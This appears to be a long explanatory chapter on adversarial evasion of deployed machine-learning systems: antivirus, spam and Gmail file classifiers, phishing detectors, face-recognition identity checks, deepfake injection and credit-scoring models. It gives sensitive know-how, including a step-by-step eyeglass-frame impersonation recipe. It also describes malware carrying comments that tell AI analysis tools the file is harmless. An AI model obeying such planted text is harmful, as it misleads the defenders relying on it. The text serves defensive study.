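In July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to get most malicious programs past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that classified files with a neural network. The method appended text from a harmless program to the malicious file. This left the program's behaviour unchanged but strongly affected the model's score. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning from a US clearing house for software flaws, notes that attackers didn't have to rewrite the malware.

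The harmless program was a popular computer game. According to the trade publication SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms, and this biased the model in favour of anything that resembled them. One of Lowd and Meek's spam filters was similarly vulnerable to single good words.

Such a bias also explains why one addition worked on many files. Suppose a simplified model adds up evidence, blocks any file that scores above 0, and subtracts 5 if the file contains the game's text. Adding that text then gets every malicious file that originally scored below 5 past the model. The added text is the counterpart of a universal perturbation for images. A neural network isn't a simple sum, which may be why some files were still blocked.

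Reported success rates differ. Skylight reported 100 per cent for the ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and close to 90 per cent for a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The CERT warning gives a rate of about 85 per cent, and cites 50 per cent from Cylance's own tests. Even at 50 per cent, an attacker with several malicious programs could expect some to get through.

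Cylance disputed the word "universal". In a blog post quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*, the company said the method misled the model only "in limited circumstances". It sent customers an automatic update on 21 July, three days after Skylight's announcement. The update added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

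Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center agreed that the update should stop the specific text Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for similar attacks. Skylight kept the name of the game secret, but Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* that Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing.

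### A copy of a spam filter

Researchers used a surrogate model to attack Proofpoint's email filter. Proofpoint's software wrote its spam scores into email headers, so an outsider could collect the scores and train a copy of the scoring model. The copy showed which words earned good scores, and the researchers used this to write emails that got past the real filter. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, traces the case to a 2019 talk at the DerbyCon security conference.

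Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the problem low severity, 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The company said the copied score was an intermediate result used only against spam, not malware, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It said most customers also used a second engine, which adjusted its scores in real time for each recipient. These are the vendor's own claims, but frequent updates do make the attack harder, because the attacker's copy may be out of date before the emails go out.

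Vassilev and colleagues list the Cylance and Proofpoint cases as demonstrations by researchers that did not result in attacks in the wild. The cases show that the products had exploitable weaknesses, but provide no evidence that criminals used those weaknesses.

### Why the changed file must still run

An attack on an image classifier produces a list of pixel values, and any such list within the permitted range is an image. Many malware models instead receive features, which are measurements that software computes from a file. An attacker can easily choose new feature values, but then has to build a file that produces them.

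Suppose a scanner records whether a program encrypts data (1 or 0), the size of the file, and the share of it that is readable text. An image-style attack might recommend an encryption value of 0.4, a slightly smaller file and more text. But the encryption value can only be 0 or 1, and setting it to 0 means removing the encryption, which ransomware needs to lock files. Adding text also makes the file larger, when the attack called for a smaller one. *How to Train your Antivirus* describes these three obstacles in general terms: attackers can't reliably turn features back into a program, the program has to keep working, and each real change has side effects on other features.

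The two kinds of attack can be written as

image-style: minimise s(φ(z) + δ), with δ within the budget

problem-space: minimise s(φ(T(z))), with T(z) still a working file

Here z is the original file, φ(z) its features and s the model's score for "malicious". The first search changes the features by δ and may end with features that no file could have. The second searches over real changes T to the file, such as adding unused content, and recomputes the features after each change. Researchers call restrictions on T problem-space constraints.

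The constraints make an attack harder but not impossible. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) reports an automated method that took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious Android program into a variant that evaded a hardened classifier.

A phishing page has to keep deceiving people. If an attacker deleted everything that resembles the imitated company, few visitors would type in a password. In *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors. The realistic attacks lowered performance by 3 to 10 per cent, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. These effects are modest, but the attacks required few resources.

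### Thirteen bytes in a Gmail attachment

Few studies measure the effect of these constraints on a deployed product. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) did so for Gmail, with Google's permission. Gmail can't run its most thorough malware tests on every attachment, so a neural network called Magika helps to identify each file's type and send it to a specialised scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misclassify a PDF can avoid the PDF scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, so this was a white-box attack.

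Magika examines only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. The researchers used gradients to find the most influential bytes. To keep files valid, they changed only "blind spots", such as comments, that don't affect how the file works. They also tested how well the attack would transfer if Google kept its own version of the model private.

| Situation | Bytes changed | Success rate (per cent) |
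|---|---|---|
| Weights known, file may break | 5 | 90 |
| Weights known, file stays valid | 13 | 90 |
| Private model, one surrogate | 10 | 35 |
| Private model with final defence, many surrogates | 50 | 20 |

Keeping the file valid required 13 bytes instead of 5, which is hardly an obstacle. The success rates measure how often the attack fooled Magika, not how often it delivered malware. The researchers demonstrated the whole attack once, by sending a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They had chosen a sample that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to remove the file's extension, which could make a recipient less likely to open it.

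Retraining the model privately helped, but attackers could regain much of their lost success by training more surrogates. Adversarial training against 15-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99 per cent to below 90 per cent, too large a loss for a service that scans billions of emails. The final defence scrambles the input with a secret key and one round of a standard encryption method before the model processes it. Attacks developed on surrogates trained with other keys then transfer poorly. Google added this defence to Gmail, where it takes less than a millionth of a second per file.

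Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that counting bytes doesn't fully capture an attacker's effort. Images have a perturbation budget because a person might notice a large change, but no one notices a thousand altered bytes in a comment, and most common file formats have room for that many. Raising the requirement from 13 bytes to 50 is therefore a smaller gain than it seems. More usefully, publishing a related model no longer gives attackers an easy way to attack the private one.

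### The pages a phishing detector was unsure of

Criminals' evasion attempts are harder to study because companies rarely share data on them. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages by their appearance. The detector sent pages to human analysts when its confidence was low.

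According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 such pages. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. In their conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues give a larger total of about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 and explain that most were unlike anything in the training data. They then examined only a small subset of the rest, so the 100 may not include every adversarial page.

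The way the company selected pages also limits the conclusion. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type that blocks pages closely resembling a known brand's site without belonging to that brand, passes pages with little resemblance, and sends those in between to analysts. A phishing page that the model confidently judged harmless would pass and never join the analysts' queue. Biggio and colleagues had argued that a sensible attacker aims for such confident errors, so the sample could have missed the most sophisticated attacks.

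A phishing page must get past the detector and then deceive the person who sees it. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people without telling them that the study concerned phishing. Some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised other pages as suspicious. A company can therefore prioritise the missed pages that also fool people.

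### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that security practitioners have not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks because real attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples or gradient computations.

Outsiders can't easily study the models in Facebook's spam detector. The detector has four layers, which mix machine learning with other methods. The upper layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The detector doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer may not know which message or feature led to a block, or even that a model was involved.

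The number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort if each one takes hours of thought. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of web pages instead of adversarial algorithms. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars.

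*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to network intrusion detectors, which outsiders can't query freely and whose input features depend heavily on one another. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found that many were academic tests without malicious intent or could be largely prevented by ordinary security measures.

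The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it appears, because a successful attack may be indistinguishable from an ordinary mistake by the model, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this in their poster, writing that attackers may compute gradients after all, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

Nasr and colleagues agree that gradient attacks are rarely the easiest option, but present Gmail as an exception. Disguising malware by hand is laborious, whereas anyone could download, for free, the weights of a model that Gmail used to decide how to scan it. The argument that attackers have easier options therefore depends on each product's design, and a company that deploys a public model can't rely on it.

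Costs have also fallen since 2022, now that AI agents can write some adaptive attacks, so the claim about cost is less certain than the claim about access.

Neither claim means that evasion is rare. Cropping a logo to mislead a detector is an evasion attack, with or without gradients. Defenders should therefore test against simple tricks first. Two researchers from the study later presented 11 evasion tactics that phishers use, in a talk described on Robust Intelligence's page *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*. *I can't recognize (yet)*, by Yuan, Rado and colleagues, demonstrates another simple approach, delaying the display of a page's content to defeat detectors that classify pages by appearance.

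### Attackers with language models

Language models help attackers produce new code quickly. Traditional antivirus software relies partly on signatures, patterns taken from known malware, and a newly written program may match none of them. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an attack on 3 June 2026 in which an intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran an AI-written script to map the victim's network. Because the script was unique, signatures were of little use, and defenders had to look for suspicious behaviour instead.

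Attackers can also automate the rewriting. In November 2025, *Malware with AI-Powered Code Mutations* (Pereira, 2025) reported that Google had found early signs of malware that uses AI to change its own code. *Касперский нашёл вредонос?* (Antipov, 2026) describes a cycle in which AI rewrites malware after Kaspersky's antivirus software detects it, then tries again. This is a simple query attack in which the attacker needs only the antivirus software's verdict, not gradients.

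The scale of the problem is less clear. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) analysed 405 malware samples that involved AI, and only 12 had appeared on the computers of customers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. Most of the others were prototypes, security tests or researchers' submissions. Kovacs (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in the title, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. But the count covers only one vendor's customers, and the sample probably excludes AI-written malware without recognisable traces of AI.

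Some malware now contains text aimed at the language models that defenders use. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. One of the earliest, a script that gave attackers remote control of a computer, began with a comment telling AI tools that the file was harmless and only generated prime numbers. Nine other scripts, from at least four actors, contained word-for-word copies of the comment.

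This is closer to prompt injection than to evasion by changing a score, but the aim is the same. Unlike the Cylance and Proofpoint cases, it appeared in attackers' own malware. The best techniques steered the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35 per cent of Fetterman's test runs. Adding such text takes almost no effort, so even that rate may make it worthwhile. However, the language model can follow the text only if it is readable, which also makes it easy to search for. Fetterman recommends designing tools to treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction.

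### What limits the damage

Layered detection gives defenders several chances to stop the same attack. Suppose three layers each independently miss 10 per cent of malicious messages. About 10 in 10,000 then get past all three. If an attacker finds a change that always defeats one layer, about 100 get through, but the other two layers still stop 99 per cent.

Real layers are less independent. In Gmail, an error by Magika could also keep a file from the scanner most likely to recognise it. Layers protect better if they examine different things, such as a file's contents, its sender and its behaviour when it runs. After the Cylance bypass, the CERT Coordination Center recommended adding checks in email servers and network equipment, and told developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

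Analysts catch some of what the models miss, and their verdicts become training data. In the detector that Draganovic and colleagues describe, a page that only partly deceives the model helps the company improve it. Some phishing still gets through because analysts can examine only a limited number of pages, and because companies set their detectors to avoid blocking legitimate sites, which customers object to.

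The speed of a defender's response matters as much as the accuracy of its detector. Cylance updated its customers' software within three days, whereas a carmaker may need to replace headlights or cameras to stop some attacks on traffic signs. Apruzzese (2022) points out that a phishing page becomes useless once it is on a blocklist, and that visitors must still hand over information for the phishing to succeed. A phisher may therefore gain only a few hours from a successful evasion.

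These limits work best against criminals who need many victims. An attacker targeting one company may need only one employee to open a file, and can do lasting damage before the next update.

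## Face checks for identity

Criminals can use stolen personal details to open a bank account or claim a benefit in someone else's name, but online applicants usually have to pass an automated identity check. In the standard check, as the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes it, software examines a picture of the applicant's passport, identity card or driving licence, and a face-matching model compares the document's photo with a selfie or short video. Many systems add a liveness check, which tests whether a living person is in front of the camera.

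A face-matching model typically turns each face into a list of numbers and judges two pictures to show the same person if their lists are similar enough. A stricter threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine applicants. Researchers have fooled face-recognition models with computed patterns, but the fraudsters in the best-documented cases used wigs, forged licences and edited photographs.

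### The printed eyeglass frames

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) described printed eyeglass frames that made face-recognition networks misidentify the wearer. Dodging is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the network gives any wrong name. Impersonation is a targeted attack, so the network must name a particular other person. Dodging might help someone avoid being recognized by a shop's cameras, but it won't help someone open an account, because the check fails if the face doesn't match the document.

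To impersonate someone, the attacker works as follows:

1. Take 30 to 50 photographs of the wearer without the frames.
2. Draw frames of a single colour onto each photograph, shifted by up to three pixels and rotated by up to four degrees, because real glasses move on the face.
3. Compute the gradient and adjust the colours to reduce the total below.
4. Repeat up to 300 times, then print the frames and fix them to a real pair of glasses.

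sum over x of L(x + r, target) + 0.15 · TV(r) + 0.25 · NPS(r)

Each x is a photograph, r is the pattern on the frames, and L is the loss for the target's name. TV and NPS are the smoothness and printability terms that researchers also use for stickers and patches. To dodge recognition, the attacker instead raises the loss for the wearer's own name. The computation took about four hours on a laptop, and printing a pair of frames cost about 22 cents.

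Sharif and colleagues chose glasses because faint changes to the whole face would not survive printing. These changes worked in every digital test, but they altered each pixel by only 1.7 brightness steps on average, while printing and scanning a pattern added an average error of 22.9.

Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, including the wearers. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each attack worked. The last column counts an impersonation only if confidence exceeded 0.85 for the 10-person network or 0.90 for the 143-person network.

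| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100 | Milla Jovovich | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| 10 people | B | 97.2 | Wearer C | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| 10 people | C | 80.0 | Clive Owen | 16.1 | 0 |
| 143 people | A | 100 | John Malkovich | 100 | 100 |
| 143 people | B | 100 | Colin Powell | 16.2 | 0 |
| 143 people | C | 100 | Carson Daly | 100 | 100 |

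Dodging nearly always worked, although wearer C needed larger frames against the smaller network. Impersonation depended heavily on the pair of faces, and the threshold stopped the two weakest attempts completely. But thresholds also reject some genuine pictures. At a threshold of 0.85, the smaller network accepted only about 92 per cent of them. Eliminating false matches on the larger network would have reduced its acceptance of genuine pictures to 41 per cent.

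The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. The results are good evidence that the attack can work, but they are of little use for estimating how often it would work with a phone camera in someone's kitchen.

Sharif and colleagues also attacked Face++, a commercial service, after training it on the same people as the smaller network. Their query attack succeeded in all four impersonations they tried, and the average number of queries ranged from 25 to 134, but they added the eyeglass frames digitally and never printed them. Face++ returned its three most likely names with confidence scores, which guided the search, whereas an identity check may tell the applicant only whether they passed.

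*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) describes eyeglass frames that are more robust and less conspicuous than earlier ones. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif) adapts physical attacks to the near-infrared cameras common in access control. Physical tests of computed patterns on current commercial identity checks are hard to find, so the risk to those products is uncertain. Operators can prevent attacks that rely on glasses by asking applicants to take their glasses off.

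### Masks, wigs and forged licences

During the pandemic, several American states used the company ID.me to verify people claiming unemployment benefits. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. In these attempts, people wore masks, showed images or videos of someone else, or used deepfakes, which are pictures or videos of a person that AI has generated or altered.

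The figure counts attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show how often attempts succeed. ID.me's numbers also call for some caution. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* found that estimates attributed to Blake Hall, ID.me's chief executive, put national unemployment fraud at $100 billion and, within months, at $400 billion. Hall disputed the lowest figure and said the estimates had grown as the company screened more claimants.

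Vassilev and colleagues also cite a New Jersey man who got fake driving licences past ID.me while wearing wigs. When prosecutors charged him, they said he had tried to obtain $2.5 million through the fraud. According to the Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022), he submitted forged licences and photographs of himself in a curly wig. He looked the same in at least 78 claims, whatever the age or sex of the person he was impersonating, and California approved about 68 of them.

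The total grew as the case went on, and the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison* lists at least 180 false claims, $7.5 million sought and at least $3.4 million lost. ID.me's investigators had identified him, and the federal investigation began in December 2020, but prosecutors say the scheme ran until as late as December 2021, so detecting him didn't immediately stop the losses.

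If the forged licences showed the man's own face, as these accounts suggest, the face-matching model correctly matched the licence photo to his selfie. The error was accepting the licence as genuine, so a model that resisted every computed adversarial pattern would have made the same match.

The table applies this distinction to the main methods.

| Method | Does the face-matching model err? | What could stop it |
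|---|---|---|
| Computed eyeglass frames | Yes | A more robust model, or a request to remove glasses |
| Forged licence with the fraudster's own photo | No | Document checks, or a search for repeated faces |
| Mask, photo or video of the victim | Usually not, since the faces do look alike | A liveness check |
| Face-swapped video sent without using the camera | Usually not | Liveness and device checks |

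Strictly, only the frames are an evasion attack on the matching model. A mask or deepfake can evade the separate model that judges liveness. The forged licence is ordinary forgery, although Vassilev and colleagues list the wig case under evasion. The agency loses the same money whether the method is evasion or forgery, so it has to stop both.

### Forty-seven accounts at a Dutch bank

A recent case in the Netherlands is closer to a true evasion attack. The bank ABN AMRO asks new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that a man got past the software with doctored images of his own face. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat and sent copies of their identity papers.

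An Amsterdam court convicted a man in June 2026 of a fraud involving deepfakes and 47 bank accounts and sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to the Dutch news site Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). He denied knowing about the deepfakes and said that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images.

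Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports that a man used deepfake photos of victims to open 47 accounts at ABN AMRO over a period of months. The fraud was discovered when one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face, a mismatch that a human reviewer would probably have noticed at once. Criminals used the accounts partly for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. Prosecutors asked for only €6,240 in compensation for ABN AMRO, so much of the harm probably fell on people who had never dealt with the bank's identity check.

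### Liveness checks and video fed past the camera

A liveness check may look for signs of a screen, paper or mask in the picture. It may also ask the applicant to blink or turn their head at an unpredictable moment, which a recording can't do on request. These checks counter presentation attacks, which the international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1, as quoted in Shufti Pro's *Identity Fraud Report 2026*, defines as presenting something to the biometric sensor to interfere with the system. Sharif and colleagues wrote in 2016 that liveness checks could largely stop masks and downloaded photographs. They would be less useful against eyeglass frames with a pattern computed to fool the face recognition model, because the wearer is alive and can follow instructions.

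In an injection attack, the fraudster bypasses the device's camera by using a program called a virtual camera, which sends prepared video to the identity-checking software as if the device's camera had captured it. CyberSec24's *Deepfake ID Checks Surge as Driver’s Licenses Are Targeted* (2026) notes that criminals also replay genuine videos stolen from their victims. A detector that checks only for signs of AI generation would not flag these videos.

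Researchers printed glasses mainly because no printer can reproduce faint changes across a whole face. Injection also removes this obstacle, since an attacker who controls the exact pixels could, in principle, add those changes. They would still need the model's weights, a good surrogate model or many attempts, and a convincing face swap may make the extra work unnecessary.

The World Economic Forum examined 17 face-swapping tools collected from criminal forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send the result to a virtual camera. Six preserved subtle expressions well. Delays in responding to prompts were a common weakness. These findings come from the tools' documentation rather than tests. Newer tools may well be better.

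The same study examined eight injection tools. Three were free, and the others cost roughly $10 to $3,000. Most seemed unlikely to reliably defeat systems that used changing prompts and checked the app and device for tampering. Timing is harder to fake than appearance because the swapped face has to respond to each prompt without a noticeable delay.

### How fast deepfake attempts are growing

Most recent figures come from companies that sell identity checks. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* cites the 2026 report of one such company, Entrust, in which deepfakes made up one in five biometric fraud attempts, deepfaked selfies had increased by 58 per cent, and injection attacks had increased by 40 per cent. The data come from Entrust's own checks between September 2024 and September 2025, according to its *Deepfakes, Social Engineering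 and Injection Attacks on the Rise*. In November 2026, CyberSec24 reported a newer Entrust figure, a 165 per cent rise in deepfake detections over the previous year.

Another vendor, iProov, reports much larger figures. Its *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026) gives the 1,151 per cent rise for the second half of 2025 and a 741 per cent increase over the year. A rise of 1,151 per cent means about 12.5 times as many attacks, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether they rose from 10 to 125 or from 10,000 to 125,000.

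Detection counts can also rise because detectors improve, and they leave out every attack that succeeded. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin (2025), three executives of the vendor Sumsub writing for the World Economic Forum, report that identity fraud as a whole is declining while attacks become more complex. The vendors' figures support the view that deepfakes and injection are growing, but they depend too much on each company's customers and methods to give a rate for banks in general.

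### Human review and its costs

Hong Kong banks have been testing deepfake detectors under their regulator's supervision. Liang (2026), in *Hong Kong banks test AI deepfake detection in HKMA sandbox*, reports that Ping An achieved more than 96 per cent accuracy. Suppose a detector is right 96 per cent of the time for both genuine and fake applicants, and one application in 1,000 is fake. Among 100,000 applications, it would catch 96 of the 100 fakes but also flag 3,996 genuine applicants. About 98 per cent of its alarms would be false, so staff would still need to check flagged applications before rejecting them.

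ID.me sent applicants who failed the automated check to a video call with an employee, who could look at further documents. According to Reuters' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost*, about 15 per cent of unemployment claimants needed such a call. The reviewer can ask unexpected questions, but a real-time face swap might deceive a person too, and large numbers of calls cause delays.

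These errors harm genuine applicants. Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) describes a Texas woman who could barely pay her rent and seemed eligible for benefits. The state denied her claim because she had failed the automated identity check.

There is also evidence that the checks reduce fraud. *Unemployment Insurance Fraud in the Debit Card Market* (Khetan, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2024) uses 35 million debit-card transactions to compare states that introduced identity verification at different times. Verification reduced payouts to suspicious cards by 27 per cent and left other cards largely unaffected. This is stronger evidence than a vendor's count of blocked attempts because it measures money paid out. But most suspicious payments continued, and an average across many cards can hide serious harm to a few genuine claimants.

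### Why fraudsters keep trying

A fraudster who passes with a false identity can make money immediately. The New Jersey man's scheme cost at least $3.4 million over about 180 claims, or roughly $19,000 per claim, and needed little equipment beyond forged licences and a wig. Fraudsters can also tell whether an attempt worked, because the account opens or the debit card arrives in the post.

Attackers can try again after a failed attempt. If an attack works 16 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, four attempts give about an even chance of at least one success, and ten give more than 80 per cent. Real attempts with the same face and method are not fully independent. Limiting attempts helps only if the operator can tell that they come from the same source, and fraudsters use software that imitates different devices to prevent this.

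Comparing new selfies with earlier ones makes retrying riskier. Reuters reported that ID.me kept selfies for this purpose. Someone who applies under many names then has to match each stolen document without matching their own earlier selfies, which combines impersonation with dodging. The man in the curly wig looked the same in 78 claims and apparently did not try to avoid matching his earlier selfies.

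## Credit, fraud and forecasting models

Once an applicant passes an identity check, many lenders use a credit-scoring model to estimate how likely the applicant is to default (fail to repay). A payment-fraud model estimates the probability that a thief is making a particular card payment. A demand forecast estimates how many units of a product a shop will sell next week. All three models work on tables, with one row per applicant, payment or week and one column per field. Outsiders supply part of each row for the credit and fraud models, but almost none of the data for the demand forecast.

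### How a table differs from a picture

An attacker can change many thousands of numbers independently in a picture file, but a loan application may have only 28 fields, some of them numbers and others categories with no intermediate values. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data and described the rules an altered row must obey. The attacker can't change some fields, such as a date of birth. Every field must hold a permitted value, and some fields depend on others. For example, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus card debt. Only 13 of the studies enforced all of these rules, which resemble the constraints on malicious files and phishing pages.

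Tables also have no clear equivalent of an invisible change to an image. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" alters one field but describes a person in a very different situation. Even so, 34 of the 53 studies used image-style distances as an attack objective, and only 11 considered whether the altered row would look plausible. *TabAttackBench* (2025) measures an attack's success and its noticeability separately, because attacks that do well on one may do badly on the other.

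It can be unclear whether the model has made an error. If an applicant pays off a credit card and gets a better score, the model has worked as intended. If the applicant invents a higher salary, the model has correctly processed a false statement, but the lender still makes a bad loan.

### A credit score with four fields

A small example shows how much an applicant can achieve with false statements. All its figures are illustrative. The lender uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields to get a sum z and converts it into a probability of default:

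p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sum starts at −2.3. The lender approves applications with a probability below 10 per cent, so z must be below about −2.20.

| Field | Source | Effect on z | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years | Credit bureau | +0.70 each | 1 | 0 |
| Share of card limits in use | Credit bureau | +0.02 per percentage point | 60% | 45% |
| Annual income | Applicant | −0.015 per £1,000 | £32,000 | £32,000 |
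| Years in current job | Applicant | −0.06 per year | 2 | 2 |

For A, z = −2.3 + 0.70 + 1.20 − 0.48 − 0.12 = −1.00, which gives a default probability of 26.9 per cent. For B, z = −2.3 + 0 + 0.90 − 0.48 − 0.12 = −2.00, which gives 11.9 per cent. The lender rejects both.

Suppose the lender would not question a claimed income of up to £40,000 or up to six years in the job. Claiming both maximums lowers z by 8 × 0.015 + 4 × 0.06 = 0.36. Applicant A still has a probability of 20.4 per cent and gets no loan. A would have to claim an income of nearly £112,000 to get one by exaggerating income alone. Applicant B's probability falls to 8.6 per cent, and the lender approves the loan. Within these limits, lying works only for applicants whose true answers give a probability between 10 and about 13.7 per cent.

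The example also shows that a lender who can check only one field should check time in the job rather than income. B's probability then stays at 10.7 per cent and the application fails, whereas a check on income alone would still let B get approved by lying about the job. The importance of checking a field depends on its weight multiplied by how far an applicant can plausibly misstate it.

B can guess without a gradient that a higher income and a longer time in a job will help. Computation adds much less here than it does with pictures. By the square-root rule, aligning the changes to two equally weighted fields makes them only about 1.4 times as effective as random changes, compared with about 388 times for 150,528 pixel values.

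Credit bureau data is harder to falsify, but people can still manipulate it. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes "piggybacking", in which an American company charges a fee to add someone to a stranger's well-managed card account as an authorised user. The person never gets a card, but the account's good history enters their credit record. FICO, a leading score developer, announced in 2007 that its next model would exclude such accounts. After warnings that this might break a US lending rule, it gave them less weight instead. Excluding them would have left overall accuracy statistically unchanged but made the score less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

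### Attacks on credit models

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) reported the first detailed test on a bank's own system, a model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used to approve overdrafts. The model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, and it had processed more than 400,000 requests. An attacker could alter 16 of the 46 fields in each request.

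Three existing attacks, including PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, found altered requests that changed the classification in 17 to 80 per cent of cases. Every one of those requests broke the bank's rules about valid data, so the real success rate was zero. Ghamizi and colleagues then used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates from a group, combines them and alters them at random. It minimised

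2p + d + 100/a + 1000v

where p is the model's probability for the correct answer (rejection), d the distance from the original request, a the overdraft amount and v a measure of how badly the request breaks the rules. The large weight on v pushes the search towards valid requests before it improves anything else.

The algorithm found a valid request for a worthwhile sum from 8.45 per cent of 4,000 starting cases. After the researchers retrained the model on the altered requests, the same attack found none from 4,000 new cases, but they didn't test the retrained model against a different attack. The search needed the model's scores for hundreds of thousands of candidates per starting case. A customer could hardly submit that many overdraft requests, so a real attacker would need a copy of the model.

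In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues attacked a model they had trained on 1,000 German loan applications. They adapted three query attacks to produce only permitted values and to leave four of the 20 fields unchanged, including age and credit history. Each attack succeeded on every application that the model had correctly rejected. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account, which a real lender could often check, lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the rejection threshold of 0.192.

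They also used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then sent them to an undisclosed fraud-detection system in production. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals but accepted only six of the 44 (13.6 per cent) without human review. With so few transactions, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 6 and 27 per cent. That is still far below the 100 per cent success rate in the laboratory, although the two tests used different data.

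*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 deep-learning models, some on 1.2 million applications to the American online lender Lending Club. The attack began with a version of PGD that penalises broken rules and repairs the row after each step, then used a slower genetic search on the rows where PGD failed. The table gives percentage accuracy on the loan data for five model designs.

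| Model | Ordinary training, unaltered | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, unaltered | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These models performed similarly on ordinary data, but only STG withstood the attack without special training. STG learns to leave out less useful fields, which may give an attacker fewer fields to exploit. Adversarial training worked very well for two designs but made STG and TabNet useless even on unaltered applications. Simonetto and colleagues also found that attacks that ignored the rules between fields gave misleading results about which models were robust.

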